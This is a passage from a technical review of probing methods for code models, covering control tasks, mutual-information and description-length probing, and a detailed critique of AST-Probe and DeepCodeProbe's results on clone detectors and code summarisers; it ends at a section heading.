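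Some recent studies use a simpler control that cannot measure memorisation. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) randomly shuffled the labels of a three-way task, and average accuracy fell to 33.2%, compared with 69% to 91% for the real labels. But any probe, however large, scores at chance when the test labels are unrelated to the training labels. A shuffled-label control can therefore reveal little beyond faults such as test data leaking into training.

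*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) has the same difficulty with code. It uses linear probes to predict which of eight data types a function's argument has, and its control task gives each example a fresh random label. Control accuracy stayed near 12.5%, so selectivity is just accuracy minus about 12.5 points. A more informative check gave variables names that contradict their types, such as a name containing "int" for a string. For probes trained on Python without type annotations, selectivity fell from 84 to 61 points on the code model CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 on SantaCoder. The names had contributed to the result, but much of the selectivity remained when they were misleading.

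### A control task for pairs of programs

Hewitt and Liang's control task requires items that recur, as words do. Programs recur in a clone dataset because each one appears in many pairs. The following design, which is a proposal rather than an established procedure, adapts their idea to clone pairs.

Take 100 contest problems with ten solutions each, where two solutions to the same problem count as clones. Shuffle the 1,000 programs into 100 random groups of ten, and write $g(A)$ for the group of program $A$. The control label of a pair is

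$$y(A,B) = \begin{cases} \text{clone} & \text{if } g(A) = g(B) \\ \text{non-clone} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This task has 4,500 clone pairs, exactly as many as the real one, but on average only about 40 of them are real clones. It also keeps the rule that if A is a clone of B and B is a clone of C, then A is a clone of C. Shuffling the labels of the pairs directly would break that rule and produce a task that a probe could not solve even by memorising a group for every program.

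If the researcher splits the programs before forming pairs, no probe can beat chance on the control task, because an unseen program's random group can't be predicted. Selectivity is then again accuracy minus chance. To measure memorisation, the researcher needs a second split that divides only the pairs. Training might then include (A,B) and (B,C), and testing (A,C), which a probe can answer if it has memorised the groups. Both the real and control scores used to calculate selectivity must come from this second split. A linear probe on $\lvert u - v \rvert$ with 769 parameters should do badly on thousands of such pairs, while a large network on the concatenated embeddings might do well.

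A control can be designed around a shortcut that a probe might exploit, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by working out a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. For clones, a comparable control could shuffle the labels among code pairs with similar proportions of shared words.

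### Can an embedding contain more than the program?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define what an embedding $R$ encodes about a target $T$ as the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embedding. For equal numbers of clones and non-clones, $H(T)$ is one bit. A probe's average error, measured in bits as its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so

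$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A more accurate probe brings the right-hand side closer to its true value. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, whatever its size, and asking whether the embedding encodes the target or the probe has learned the task poses a false choice.

This definition has an awkward consequence. If a detector $f$ computes its embeddings from programs $A$ and $B$, then

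$$I(T; f(A), f(B)) \le I(T; A, B).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. A computation can lose information about its input but cannot add any. If the network gives every program a different embedding, it loses nothing and the two sides are equal. The trained detector, an untrained one and the plain text of the programs then all contain the same information about clones. For semantic clones, the texts of two programs determine whether they behave alike, so as measured by mutual information the answer is fully present in the text, even though no algorithm can work it out for every pair.

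Pimentel and colleagues measured how much BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of about 4% of that entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, always by less than 9%. For dependency labels, which say how two words in a sentence are related, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most about 12%.

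They concede that most researchers who prefer small probes care instead about how easily the information can be extracted. For a clone detector, that is usually the better question. If the detector's comparison component is a single linear layer, that layer cannot directly use information that only a deep network can extract, so the natural test is a probe of the same form. A large probe suits other questions, such as whether information survives at all after the detector has cut off long programs or pooled their tokens, since two different programs can then have the same embedding.

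A probe may easily read information that the model still has difficulty decoding. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave short Python programs to the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They tried to read each program's result from the hidden states, both with a linear probe and by having the model's own remaining layers decode it without seeing the code again. Where both methods succeeded, the probe could read the result an average of 10.7 layers earlier.

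### Counting the effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes how much effort it takes to extract the labels from the embeddings. In its setup, a sender has the embeddings and the labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the embeddings. If the embeddings make the labels easy to predict, a probe soon learns the pattern and the sender needs few bits.

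In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in $m$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_m$. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and train it again on everything up to that point. The total is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

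where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embedding and label of example $i$, and $q_j(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label that it predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers for 1,000 pairs and two labels:

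| Pairs sent | Pairs the probe has trained on | Trained detector | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.40 = 40 bits | 100 × 0.90 = 90 bits |
| 201–500 | 200 | 300 × 0.20 = 60 bits | 300 × 0.60 = 180 bits |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 500 × 0.10 = 50 bits | 500 × 0.12 = 60 bits |
| Total | | 250 bits | 430 bits |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits. The two probes are almost equally accurate by the last block, but their description lengths differ by 180 bits because the probe on the untrained network needed many more examples to reach that accuracy.

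Voita and Titov found the same pattern in real embeddings. When they probed ELMo's plain word vectors, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than for the real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the real tags always had the shorter description length. In separate experiments, accuracy on parts of speech differed by about two points between trained and untrained versions of ELMo (97.8% and 95.7%), but the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained version and 294,000 with the untrained one.

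Description lengths still need to be compared with baselines. The untrained ELMo shortened the code for parts of speech to about a thirty-eighth of its original length, which would look impressive on its own, but the trained model shortened it to about a fifty-ninth. The total also grows with the size of the dataset and depends on the choice of blocks and the type of probe, so only figures from the same setup are comparable. Still, description length makes the dispute over probe size measurable, because a large probe that needs many examples to reach high accuracy will have a longer total.

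### What low accuracy can mean

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a property linearly encoded at a layer if there exist weights $W$ and $b$ that keep a linear probe's average error on a stated set of inputs below a stated limit. A successful probe supplies such weights, but a training run can fail to find them even if they exist.

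A probe's accuracy may be low because the researcher posed the target badly. The survey describes probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a non-linear encoding. Accuracy rose to 99% when the target was whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The embedding encoded the piece's owner rather than its colour. Working out the colour from the owner requires checking whether two facts match, whose piece it is and which colour is about to move, which a linear probe cannot do.

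The encoding itself can also be non-linear. Lee and colleagues cite recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells, so the information is more in a vector's length than in its direction. No flat boundary separates an inner shell from the one around it, so a linear probe fails where a small non-linear one may succeed.

Too little training data produces the same result. Pimentel and colleagues found that in six of their eleven languages, BERT seemed to contain slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible under their assumptions, and they attribute it to the difficulty of estimating information from a finite training set. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe's accuracy also varies with the optimiser, the penalty on large weights, when training stops and how classes of unequal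 size are handled.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it is trained on. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in the middle of a network, although most of the theory that predicts such encodings applies only to the last layer. One study they cite tested linear probes for truthfulness, refusal and several other properties in a 28-layer model, and found that they worked best at layer 15. A researcher who probed only that model's output would have underestimated what it encoded.

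A probe's accuracy is sometimes low because of a mistake in the code. Reviewers of *TypeProbe* suggested that tokenisation might be distorting the results. Gorgone and Carcassi then discovered that their program had split a special marker into four ordinary tokens before passing it to CodeLlama. They read the hidden state at the marker's position, and the probes became more accurate once they fixed this.

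Most of these explanations are easy to test. A researcher can try other layers and a small non-linear probe, and can plot accuracy against the number of training examples to see whether it is still rising. They can also run the same pipeline on a property that the embeddings almost certainly contain, such as program length. It is plausible that the original property is missing only if the probe still fails after these checks. The case is stronger if the same probe succeeds on the untrained network, because then the detector's training has probably removed the information or made it harder to extract.

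### Do code models encode syntax linearly?

Early probing studies of code relied on linear probes. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, tested whether that was justified. They examined code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, released between 2020 and 2023, on 3,000 Python programs. They used DirectProbe, which sorts embeddings into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label, without training a classifier. If a property is linearly encoded, one cluster per label should be enough, and additional clusters indicate a more complicated arrangement.

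All their targets concern two tokens in the same program. One is the distance between the tokens in the syntax tree, from 2 to 6. In `if x:` the distance between `if` and `x` is 2, while in `if x == y:` it is 3. Another is whether the tokens are siblings, meaning that they belong to the same small piece of the tree. The last is the type of data flow between two identifiers. For the last layer of eight models, DirectProbe produced these numbers of clusters:

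| Target | Labels | Clusters, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree distance, keyword and any token | 5 | 9–13 |
| Tree distance, keyword and identifier | 5 | 5–7 |
| Siblings, keyword and any token | 2 | 3–7 |
| Siblings, keyword and identifier | 2 | 3–4 |
| Data flow between identifiers | 3 | 3–7 |

Clusters outnumbered labels in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and target. Anand and colleagues conclude that code models encode syntax and data flow non-linearly, and that a simple probe is not enough to study them. In the other five combinations, the number of clusters equaled the number of labels, which by their criterion indicates a linear encoding. Four of those five were for the distance between keywords and identifiers.

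The extra clusters may result more from how the researchers combined the two vectors than from the models. For siblings and data flow, they concatenated the tokens' embeddings, and for tree distance they subtracted one from the other. Suppose again that each embedding has a single entry, and that two items match if both entries are 0 or both are 1. In the concatenation, the matching pairs (0,0) and (1,1) are at opposite corners of a square, and the mismatched pairs are at the other two. The two diagonals cross, so two non-overlapping clusters cannot hold the two labels, and DirectProbe would need at least three. Subtraction gives 0 for a match and 1 or −1 for a mismatch, which also takes three clusters, even though each embedding encodes its own entry in the simplest linear way. This explanation also fits Troshin and Chirkova's experiment, in which a larger probe clearly helped only with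 data flow, their one target that relates two vectors.

Anand and colleagues also report low accuracies. For GraphCodeBERT, the clusters identified 87% of siblings and 76% of non-siblings, but accuracy for the distance between a keyword and an identifier fell from 79% at distance 2 to 49% at distance 6. The largest models generally did worse: for CodeT5+ with two billion parameters, accuracy on non-siblings was only 48% when keywords were compared with all tokens. They infer that the embeddings lack the information to tell such structures apart and that bigger models encode less syntax.

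The accuracies alone don't establish either inference. Larger models tend to have longer embeddings, so the same 3,000 programs are sparser in the embedding space and the clusters may generalise less well. These accuracies also come from the last layer, whereas Troshin and Chirkova usually found syntax easiest to read in layers 4 to 10. The experiment does show that linear probes often can't recover relations between tokens from concatenated or subtracted vectors. A clone probe combines two vectors in the same way, so a linear probe's failure on those pair features is weak evidence of what the detector encodes.

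## How does DeepCodeProbe test clone detectors for the structure of their input?

*DeepCodeProbe*, by Vahid Majdinasab, Amin Nikanjam and Foutse Khomh (preprint 2024, journal version in *Empirical Software Engineering* 2025), is the most direct study of what clone detectors encode. It tests whether four small networks, two of them clone detectors, encode the syntax tree or control flow graph that they receive as input. It converts each tree or graph into three lists of numbers and trains a probe to predict those lists from the network's embeddings. The three-list format comes from an earlier probe for pretrained code models.

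### AST-Probe: recovering a whole tree

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover a program's complete syntax tree, labels included, from the token vectors of a single layer. A probe outputs numbers, so they needed a way to write a tree as lists and to rebuild the tree from them. They adapted a method for parsing English sentences. These two lines from the body of a loop can show how it works:

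```python
s = p
break
```

The root of the tree is a block with two children. One is an expression statement, whose only child is an assignment with the tokens `s`, `=` and `p`. The other is a break statement, whose only child is the token `break`. The first step gives every node above the tokens exactly two children. The expression statement has only one child, so it merges with the assignment. The assignment has three, so an extra node, written ∅, groups the last two. The break statement leads to a single token, so it disappears and its label moves to that token:

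```
block
├── expression statement + assignment
│   ├── s
│   └── ∅
│       ├── =
│       └── p
└── break  (label: break statement)
```

The second step reads three lists from this tree, known together as the $(d, c, u)$ tuple:

- **$d$** has a number for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest node above both. `s` and `=` meet at height 2, `=` and `p` at height 1, and `p` and `break` at height 3, so $d = (2, 1, 3)$.
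- **$c$** has the label of each of those meeting points: expression statement + assignment, ∅, block.
- **$u$** has the label attached to each token, which is empty for the first three and "break statement" for the last.

To rebuild the tree, a program finds the largest number in $d$. Here the third number is the largest, so the top of the tree splits between `p` and `break`, and $c$ labels that node as a block. In the left part, 2 is larger than 1, so the next split comes after `s`. The program then removes ∅ and separates the merged labels, which restores the original tree. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, so a probe that predicted (20, 5, 90) would produce the same tree.

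The probe multiplies each token vector $h_i$, which has 768 entries, by a learned matrix $B$ with 128 rows. It then predicts $d$ from the squared distance between neighbouring tokens:

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2.$$

Tokens that meet high in the tree must therefore end up far apart. The probe also learns a vector for each label. To predict $c$, it picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference between the two projected tokens. To predict $u$, it uses a single projected token instead of the difference. A penalty during training keeps the rows of $B$ at right angles and of length one. $B$ has 98,304 weights, and each label adds another 128.

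Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code samples in each of three languages and tested it on 4,000. They counted a predicted node as correct if its label, first token and last token all matched a node in the real tree. These are the F1 scores for the best layer of each model:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's word vectors only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
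| CodeBERT with random weights above the word vectors | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The large lead over both baselines is good evidence that the probe detects information the models learned in pretraining. But much of that information does not depend on training with code. RoBERTa was pretrained on English text, yet on Python it achieved about four-fifths of GraphCodeBERT's gain over the random network. Karmakar and Robbes got a similarly surprising result with BERT. An F1 score of 0.75 also means that the probe gets many nodes wrong, and the score does not show which ones. Anand and colleagues later concluded that code models encode relations among only some kinds of token.

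The best results came from the middle layers, and from projections with 64 to 128 dimensions. Hernández López and colleagues infer that the models store syntax in 8% to 17% of their 768 dimensions. That estimate depends partly on the design of the probe. If $B$ had 768 rows at right angles, it would only rotate the vectors, leaving every distance unchanged, so the probe could not filter out the parts of the embedding unrelated to syntax. A probe without the penalty could shrink those parts, and its accuracy might not fall as the number of dimensions grew.

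### How DeepCodeProbe redefines the tuple

AST-Probe needs one vector for each token, in the order of the source code. That does not suit a network that reads a tree or a graph and may produce a single vector for a whole program. Majdinasab and colleagues kept the names $d$, $c$ and $u$ but built the lists directly from the tree or graph, without making it binary first. In their general definition, they number the nodes level by level, from left to right. $d$ gives the nodes' positions, $c$ their children, or their connections in a graph, and $u$ their labels. With numbering from 1, the two-line example gives:

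| Node | Position ($d$) | Children ($c$) | Label ($u$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2, 3 | block |
| First statement | 2 | 4 | expression statement |
| Second statement | 3 | 5 | break statement |
| Assignment | 4 | 6, 7, 8 | assignment |
| Token | 5 | none | `break` |
| Token | 6 | none | `s` |
| Token | 7 | none | `=` |
| Token | 8 | none | `p` |

In practice $u$ contains numbers, because each label has an index in a vocabulary. In AST-Probe, $d$ describes the shape of the tree. In DeepCodeProbe, $d$ identifies the nodes, and the list of children describes the shape. Accuracies for $d$ therefore cannot be compared between the two studies.

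Majdinasab and colleagues reason that a model can represent a language's syntax if a probe can predict the tuple from the model's embeddings, and they take low accuracy to mean that the model cannot. They chose four models that are not large language models, that read trees or graphs instead of plain text, and that do well on benchmarks. They retrained all four from scratch with the original code and data. Each model needed its own way of building the tuple, and these versions depart from the general definition.

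### ASTNN: a list of statements

ASTNN splits a syntax tree into one tree per statement. For a statement such as a `for` loop, the header becomes one tree and each statement in the body becomes another. If ASTNN accepted Python, it would split `total` into six trees: the function header, `s = 0`, the `for` header, the `if` header, `s = s + p` and `return s`. Word2Vec, a method that learns a word's vector from the words around it, supplies a vector for each node label. The encoding, recurrent and pooling layers then turn the trees into a single vector for the program. ASTNN compares two programs' vectors to decide whether they are clones.

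Majdinasab and colleagues took embeddings from both the recurrent and the pooling layers of detectors trained on C and on Java. Pooling can discard information that the recurrent layer still has, but they report one set of accuracies per language, without separating the two layers.

The tuple for ASTNN has an entry for each statement tree. $u$ is the vocabulary index of the tree's root. $c$ is a flat list of the indices of all the nodes below that root, so it contains labels where the general definition has the positions of children. $d$ numbers the statement trees 1, 2, 3 and so on. For `total`, $d$ is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), as it is for every other program with six statement trees. A probe therefore needs only the number of statements in the program to predict $d$ for ASTNN.

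### funcGNN: the distance between two graphs

The second detector, funcGNN, is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node of a graph partly from the vectors of its neighbours. It reads the control flow graphs of two Java programs and predicts their graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Its designers assumed that this distance is smaller for clone pairs than for non-clone pairs. The assumption holds for the renamed copy of `total`, whose graph has the same shape, and for the copy that caps the result at 100, whose graph has only one more node and one more edge if labels are ignored. It is less reliable for semantic clones such as `credit`, which has no loop.

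funcGNN treats each statement as a unit instead of splitting it into words. It combines two comparisons. One uses an attention mechanism to weight the nodes and produce an embedding of the whole graph, and the other matches individual nodes in the two graphs. Majdinasab and colleagues probed the output of the graph convolution layer, where nodes exchange information with their neighbours. That layer comes before the attention mechanism. A successful probe there shows what the network has computed about a graph's nodes, but some of it may be lost before funcGNN compares the programs.

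Here $d$ contains each node's depth in the graph. In `total`, the assignment `s = 0` is at depth 0, the loop test at depth 1, `return s` and the test `p > 0` at depth 2, and `s = s + p` at depth 3. $c$ lists each edge in both directions, so the six edges of `total` produce twelve entries. $u$ contains the index of each node's label. Unlike ASTNN's $d$, this one carries some information about structure, since two programs with five nodes each can differ in their nodes' depths.

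### The other two models and the probe

The remaining models generate short English descriptions of code. SummarizationTF encodes the syntax tree of a Java program with a Tree-LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a tree instead of a sequence, and a second network generates the description. CodeSumDRL, which describes Python code, combines a recurrent network for text with another for the syntax tree. Its designers trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for descriptions that resemble human ones. Majdinasab and colleagues probed the encoder's output in both models and built the tuples from whole syntax trees. Neither model was trained to detect clones, so they are a useful comparison.

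The probe is a neural network with one hidden layer. Majdinasab and colleagues tried several probe sizes for each model, adjusting the number of hidden units to the model's size and architecture. They wanted the smallest possible probe so that it would learn little by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control task showed that a single hidden layer does not guarantee this. AST-Probe is more restrictive, because its predictions can only use distances and dot products after a linear projection.

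Each of these targets describes a single program, even when the model is a clone detector. Majdinasab and colleagues use pairs of programs only to check their method, by comparing clone pairs with other pairs.

### Are the tuples of clones alike?

The first check concerns the tuples alone, without any model. If a tuple captures syntax, the reasoning goes, then near-copies should have similar tuples. Majdinasab and colleagues took clone pairs and dissimilar pairs and calculated the cosine similarity of their tuples. They used the detectors' own datasets for ASTNN and funcGNN, ASTNN's Java clones for SummarizationTF and a separate set of Python clones for CodeSumDRL. The preprint gives these averages, in percent, with clones first and dissimilar pairs second:

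| Tuples built for | Language | $d$ | $c$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | C | 64 / 57 | 17 / 12 | 43 / 4 |
| ASTNN | Java | 80 / 42 | 50 / 16 | 76 / 54 |
| funcGNN | Java | 90 / 57 | 86 / 36 | 82 / 68 |
| SummarizationTF | Java | 75 / 33 | 83 / 60 | 74 / 51 |
| CodeSumDRL | Python | 0 / −11 | 28 / 3 | 35 / 20 |

The clones are more alike than the dissimilar pairs in all 15 comparisons. What this result means depends on what the dissimilar pairs were. Majdinasab and colleagues call them clones of types 3 and 4 when describing the method, but non-clones when reporting the results. The difference matters because a clone detector should group type 4 clones together.

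Majdinasab and colleagues describe the similar pairs as clones of types 1 and 2, which is also hard to reconcile with the numbers. Two such programs have the same number of statements, so ASTNN's $d$ should be identical for both, with a similarity of 100%, but the table has 80% for Java and 64% for C. Either the similar pairs included other types of clone, or the comparison also matched programs from different pairs.

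For ASTNN's $d$, program length alone could account for the gap between clones and other pairs. Suppose the shorter list is filled up with zeros before the comparison. `total` has six statements and the capped copy has seven, so the cosine similarity of their lists is

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 6^2}{\sqrt{(1^2 + \dots + 6^2)(1^2 + \dots + 7^2)}} = \frac{91}{\sqrt{91 \times 140}} \approx 0.81.$$

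For `total` and `credit`, which has four statements, the similarity is 0.57. These numbers depend only on the two lengths. Clones do tend to have similar numbers of statements, so a higher similarity for clones would reflect that and show little about syntax. The $c$ and $u$ lists are better evidence because they depend on which constructs the programs contain.

The negative values for CodeSumDRL raise a different problem. Positions, children and vocabulary indices are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two lists of them cannot be negative either. Majdinasab and colleagues must therefore have transformed the lists before comparing them, perhaps by subtracting an average, or made a mistake in the calculation.

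### Are the embeddings of clones alike?

The second check applies the same comparison to embeddings, and the third repeats it on networks with random weights to see what training changed. Majdinasab and colleagues emphasise that clones became more similar after training in every model. But the similarity of dissimilar pairs rose as well. Training can have this effect without teaching a network anything about clones, for example if it makes all embeddings point in roughly the same direction. A more informative quantity is the gap between the two kinds of pair, calculated here from the preprint's averages:

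| Model | Weights | Clones (%) | Dissimilar pairs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN, C | Random | 4.81 | 1.90 | 2.91 |
| | Trained | 28.89 | 20.38 | 8.51 |
| ASTNN, Java | Random | 0.42 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| | Trained | 36.43 | 20.12 | 16.31 |
| funcGNN, Java | Random | 78.46 | 71.05 | 7.41 |
| | Trained | 86.15 | 72.55 | 13.60 |
| SummarizationTF, Java | Random | 52.90 | 43.97 | 8.93 |
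| | Trained | 59.33 | 53.47 | 5.86 |
| CodeSumDRL, Python | Random | 8.71 | 3.19 | 5.52 |
| | Trained | 19.03 | 11.60 | 7.43 |

Training widened the gap for both clone detectors, as expected of networks that learned to separate clones from non-clones. The largest increase was for ASTNN on Java, from about zero to 16 points. The gap grew by only two points for CodeSumDRL. It shrank by three for SummarizationTF, because training increased the similarity of dissimilar programs more than that of clones. Majdinasab and colleagues say that SummarizationTF follows the same pattern as the other models, which is true of the clones' similarity but not of the gap.

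funcGNN with random weights already had a gap of more than seven points, presumably because similar graphs stay similar when they pass through a random network. By the same logic, the similarity of 0.42% for clones in the untrained ASTNN is surprisingly low. Its input contains no comments or spacing, so a type 1 clone gives it exactly the same input as the original, and any network with fixed weights must then produce the same embedding, for a similarity of 100%. The test pairs can have included hardly any type 1 clones, unless the two programs in each pair went through networks with different random weights. In that case ASTNN's untrained figures would not be a fair baseline.

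Majdinasab and colleagues also conclude from this comparison that the models did not memorise their training data. The comparison cannot show this, because the clone pairs for ASTNN and funcGNN came from the datasets that the models' designers supplied for training and testing. A detector that had memorised its training pairs would also place those clones closer together. Ruling out memorisation would require testing the detector on pairs of programs it had never seen.

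Cosine similarity also can't show whether clones' embeddings are close because the network encodes their structure or because it encodes the names and constants they share. To test whether the probe itself contributes to its accuracy, Majdinasab and colleagues planned to train it on embeddings from both the trained and the untrained networks and compare its accuracy on each. The preprint's tables list the probe's accuracy only for the trained networks.

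## What did DeepCodeProbe find, and do its numbers support its conclusions?

Majdinasab and colleagues ran three experiments, training probes to predict the full $(d, c, u)$ lists, then simplified lists, and then the full lists again from enlarged networks. They concluded that small models learn abstractions of syntax instead of the full syntax, that funcGNN concentrates on the edges of the control flow graph, and that a model does not need a language's full syntax to detect clones or describe code. The accuracies support these conclusions much less than they seem to. Majdinasab and colleagues do not define accuracy, and they report no baseline for any probe.

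The figures below come from the 2024 preprint of *DeepCodeProbe*. The journal version has a new subtitle, *Evaluating Code Representation Quality in Models Trained on Code*, and may contain other figures or baselines.

### The three experiments

In the first experiment the probes had to predict positions or depths ($d$), children or edges ($c$) and labels ($u$). For the second, Majdinasab and colleagues replaced $c$ with a yes-or-no flag for each node, which records whether the node has a child. They replaced $u$ with the node's label taken directly from the syntax tree, and dropped $d$ because nobody could rebuild a tree from the simplified lists anyway. They left out funcGNN, since they thought the first experiment had already shown what it learns. These are the accuracies, in percent:

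| Model | $d$ | $c$ | $u$ | Has a child? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN, C | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 | 99.17 | 62.11 |
| ASTNN, Java | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 | 97.50 | 61.25 |
| funcGNN | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 | – | – |
| SummarizationTF | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 | 73.64 | 60.97 |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 | 43.21 | 32.03 |

Majdinasab and colleagues take ASTNN's 8% as a sign that it can barely encode syntax. They suggest that the small models may lack the capacity or may not need full syntax for their tasks. They infer from the jump to 99% that ASTNN keeps an abstract outline of the tree. They attribute CodeSumDRL's small gain to its limited capacity and more complicated code encoding.

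The third experiment was meant to find out whether capacity was the obstacle. Majdinasab and colleagues enlarged the layers whose output the probe reads and left the architecture, the dataset and the amount of computation unchanged. The first row for each model repeats the original size:

| Model | Units | $d$ | $c$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN, C | 128 | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| | 256 | 13.11 | 15.02 | 15.40 |
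| | 512 | 8.62 | 8.73 | 8.73 |
| ASTNN, Java | 128 | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 |
| | 256 | 10.47 | 9.30 | 8.92 |
| | 512 | 8.94 | 8.82 | 8.95 |
| funcGNN | 512 | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 |
| | 1,024 | 44.24 | 98.60 | 39.90 |
| SummarizationTF | 512 | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 |
| | 1,024 | 13.82 | 13.81 | 13.74 |
| | 2,048 | 13.79 | 13.60 | 13.44 |
| CodeSumDRL | 512 | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 |
| | 1,024 | 50.41 | 42.75 | 36.72 |
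| | 2,048 | 50.23 | 42.97 | 36.30 |
| | 4,096 | 43.67 | 40.22 | 34.31 |

In the preprint, Majdinasab and colleagues call these sizes parameter counts, but they must be unit counts, because even a small network has thousands of weights. They conclude that extra capacity helps little, and that small models can work without full syntax if their designers choose the task and input format well.

### What counts as a correct prediction?

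The meaning of CodeSumDRL's 43.21% accuracy on the yes-or-no flag depends on how accuracy is defined. If it is the share of flags that the probe gets right, this probe does worse than a coin toss. It also does worse than giving every node the more common answer, which would be right at least half the time.

But accuracy could also be the share of programs for which the probe gets every flag right, in which case 43% might be an excellent result. If errors are independent, a probe would have to get about 96% of individual flags right to get every flag right in 43% of 20-node programs. So 43% could mean that the probe failed or that it nearly succeeded, depending on how accuracy is defined.

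The preprint's pseudocode compares the predicted lists with the real ones but does not define accuracy. The README in the public *DeepCodeProbe* repository lists commands for training and validating the probes, with separate settings for each model, but does not define accuracy either.

Neither document mentions holding back programs to test the probe. The pseudocode runs the model on its own training code and scores the probe's predictions on that code. If the probe was also trained on those programs, memorisation may have raised the high accuracies. The low accuracies would then be harder to explain, because a network with a hidden layer should usually fit at least some of its training data.

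### Did ASTNN fail, or did the probe?

The probe's 8.65% accuracy on ASTNN has little to do with syntax, because ASTNN's $d$ only numbers the statement trees 1, 2, 3 and so on. If accuracy counts individual entries, a probe that ignored the embedding and printed 1, 2, 3 and so on would get every entry right up to the last statement, so 8.65% would be far worse than using no embedding at all. If accuracy counts whole lists, the probe only has to predict how many statements the program has, and it gets that number exactly right 8.65% of the time.

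The $u$ list has a similar problem. It contains the label at the root of each statement tree, and in most programs a few kinds of statement make up most of the list. Two of the six statement trees in `total` are assignments, so always guessing "assignment" would get a third of its entries right. A probe that gets under 9% right probably does worse than this kind of guessing.

The three accuracies are also strangely similar. For C they are 8.65%, 8.63% and 8.65%, although one list contains consecutive numbers, another the labels of every node below the roots, and the third only the labels of the roots. There is no reason why these should be equally hard to predict. For SummarizationTF, all nine accuracies across three sizes of network lie between 13.4% and 14.8%. The probe may have learned to give nearly the same output whatever embedding it received, or the score may mostly reflect something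 the lists have in common, such as their length. A simple test would be to give the probe each program's embedding but score its answer against another program's lists. If accuracy did not fall, the probe was not using the embedding.

Majdinasab and colleagues built their lists directly from the tree because they expected the lists from AST-Probe's binary tree to be too long for a probe to learn. If a probe has to predict more than 4,000 numbers from an embedding with 128 entries, they argued, noise can keep its training from settling on a solution. But their own lists can be longer than AST-Probe's. For the two-line example with `s = p` and `break`, AST-Probe needs ten entries (three each for $d$ and $c$ and four for $u$), while the general DeepCodeProbe definition needs 23 (eight positions, seven children and eight labels).

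AST-Probe's task is also easier, because it predicts each entry from one or two token vectors, while a probe on ASTNN's pooling layer has to predict the lists for a whole program from a single vector. The pooling probe's failure might mean that pooling has removed the order of the statements, or that a small probe cannot recover that much information from one vector. DeepCodeProbe reports a single set of accuracies for the recurrent and pooling layers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

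### From 8% to 99% with the same embeddings

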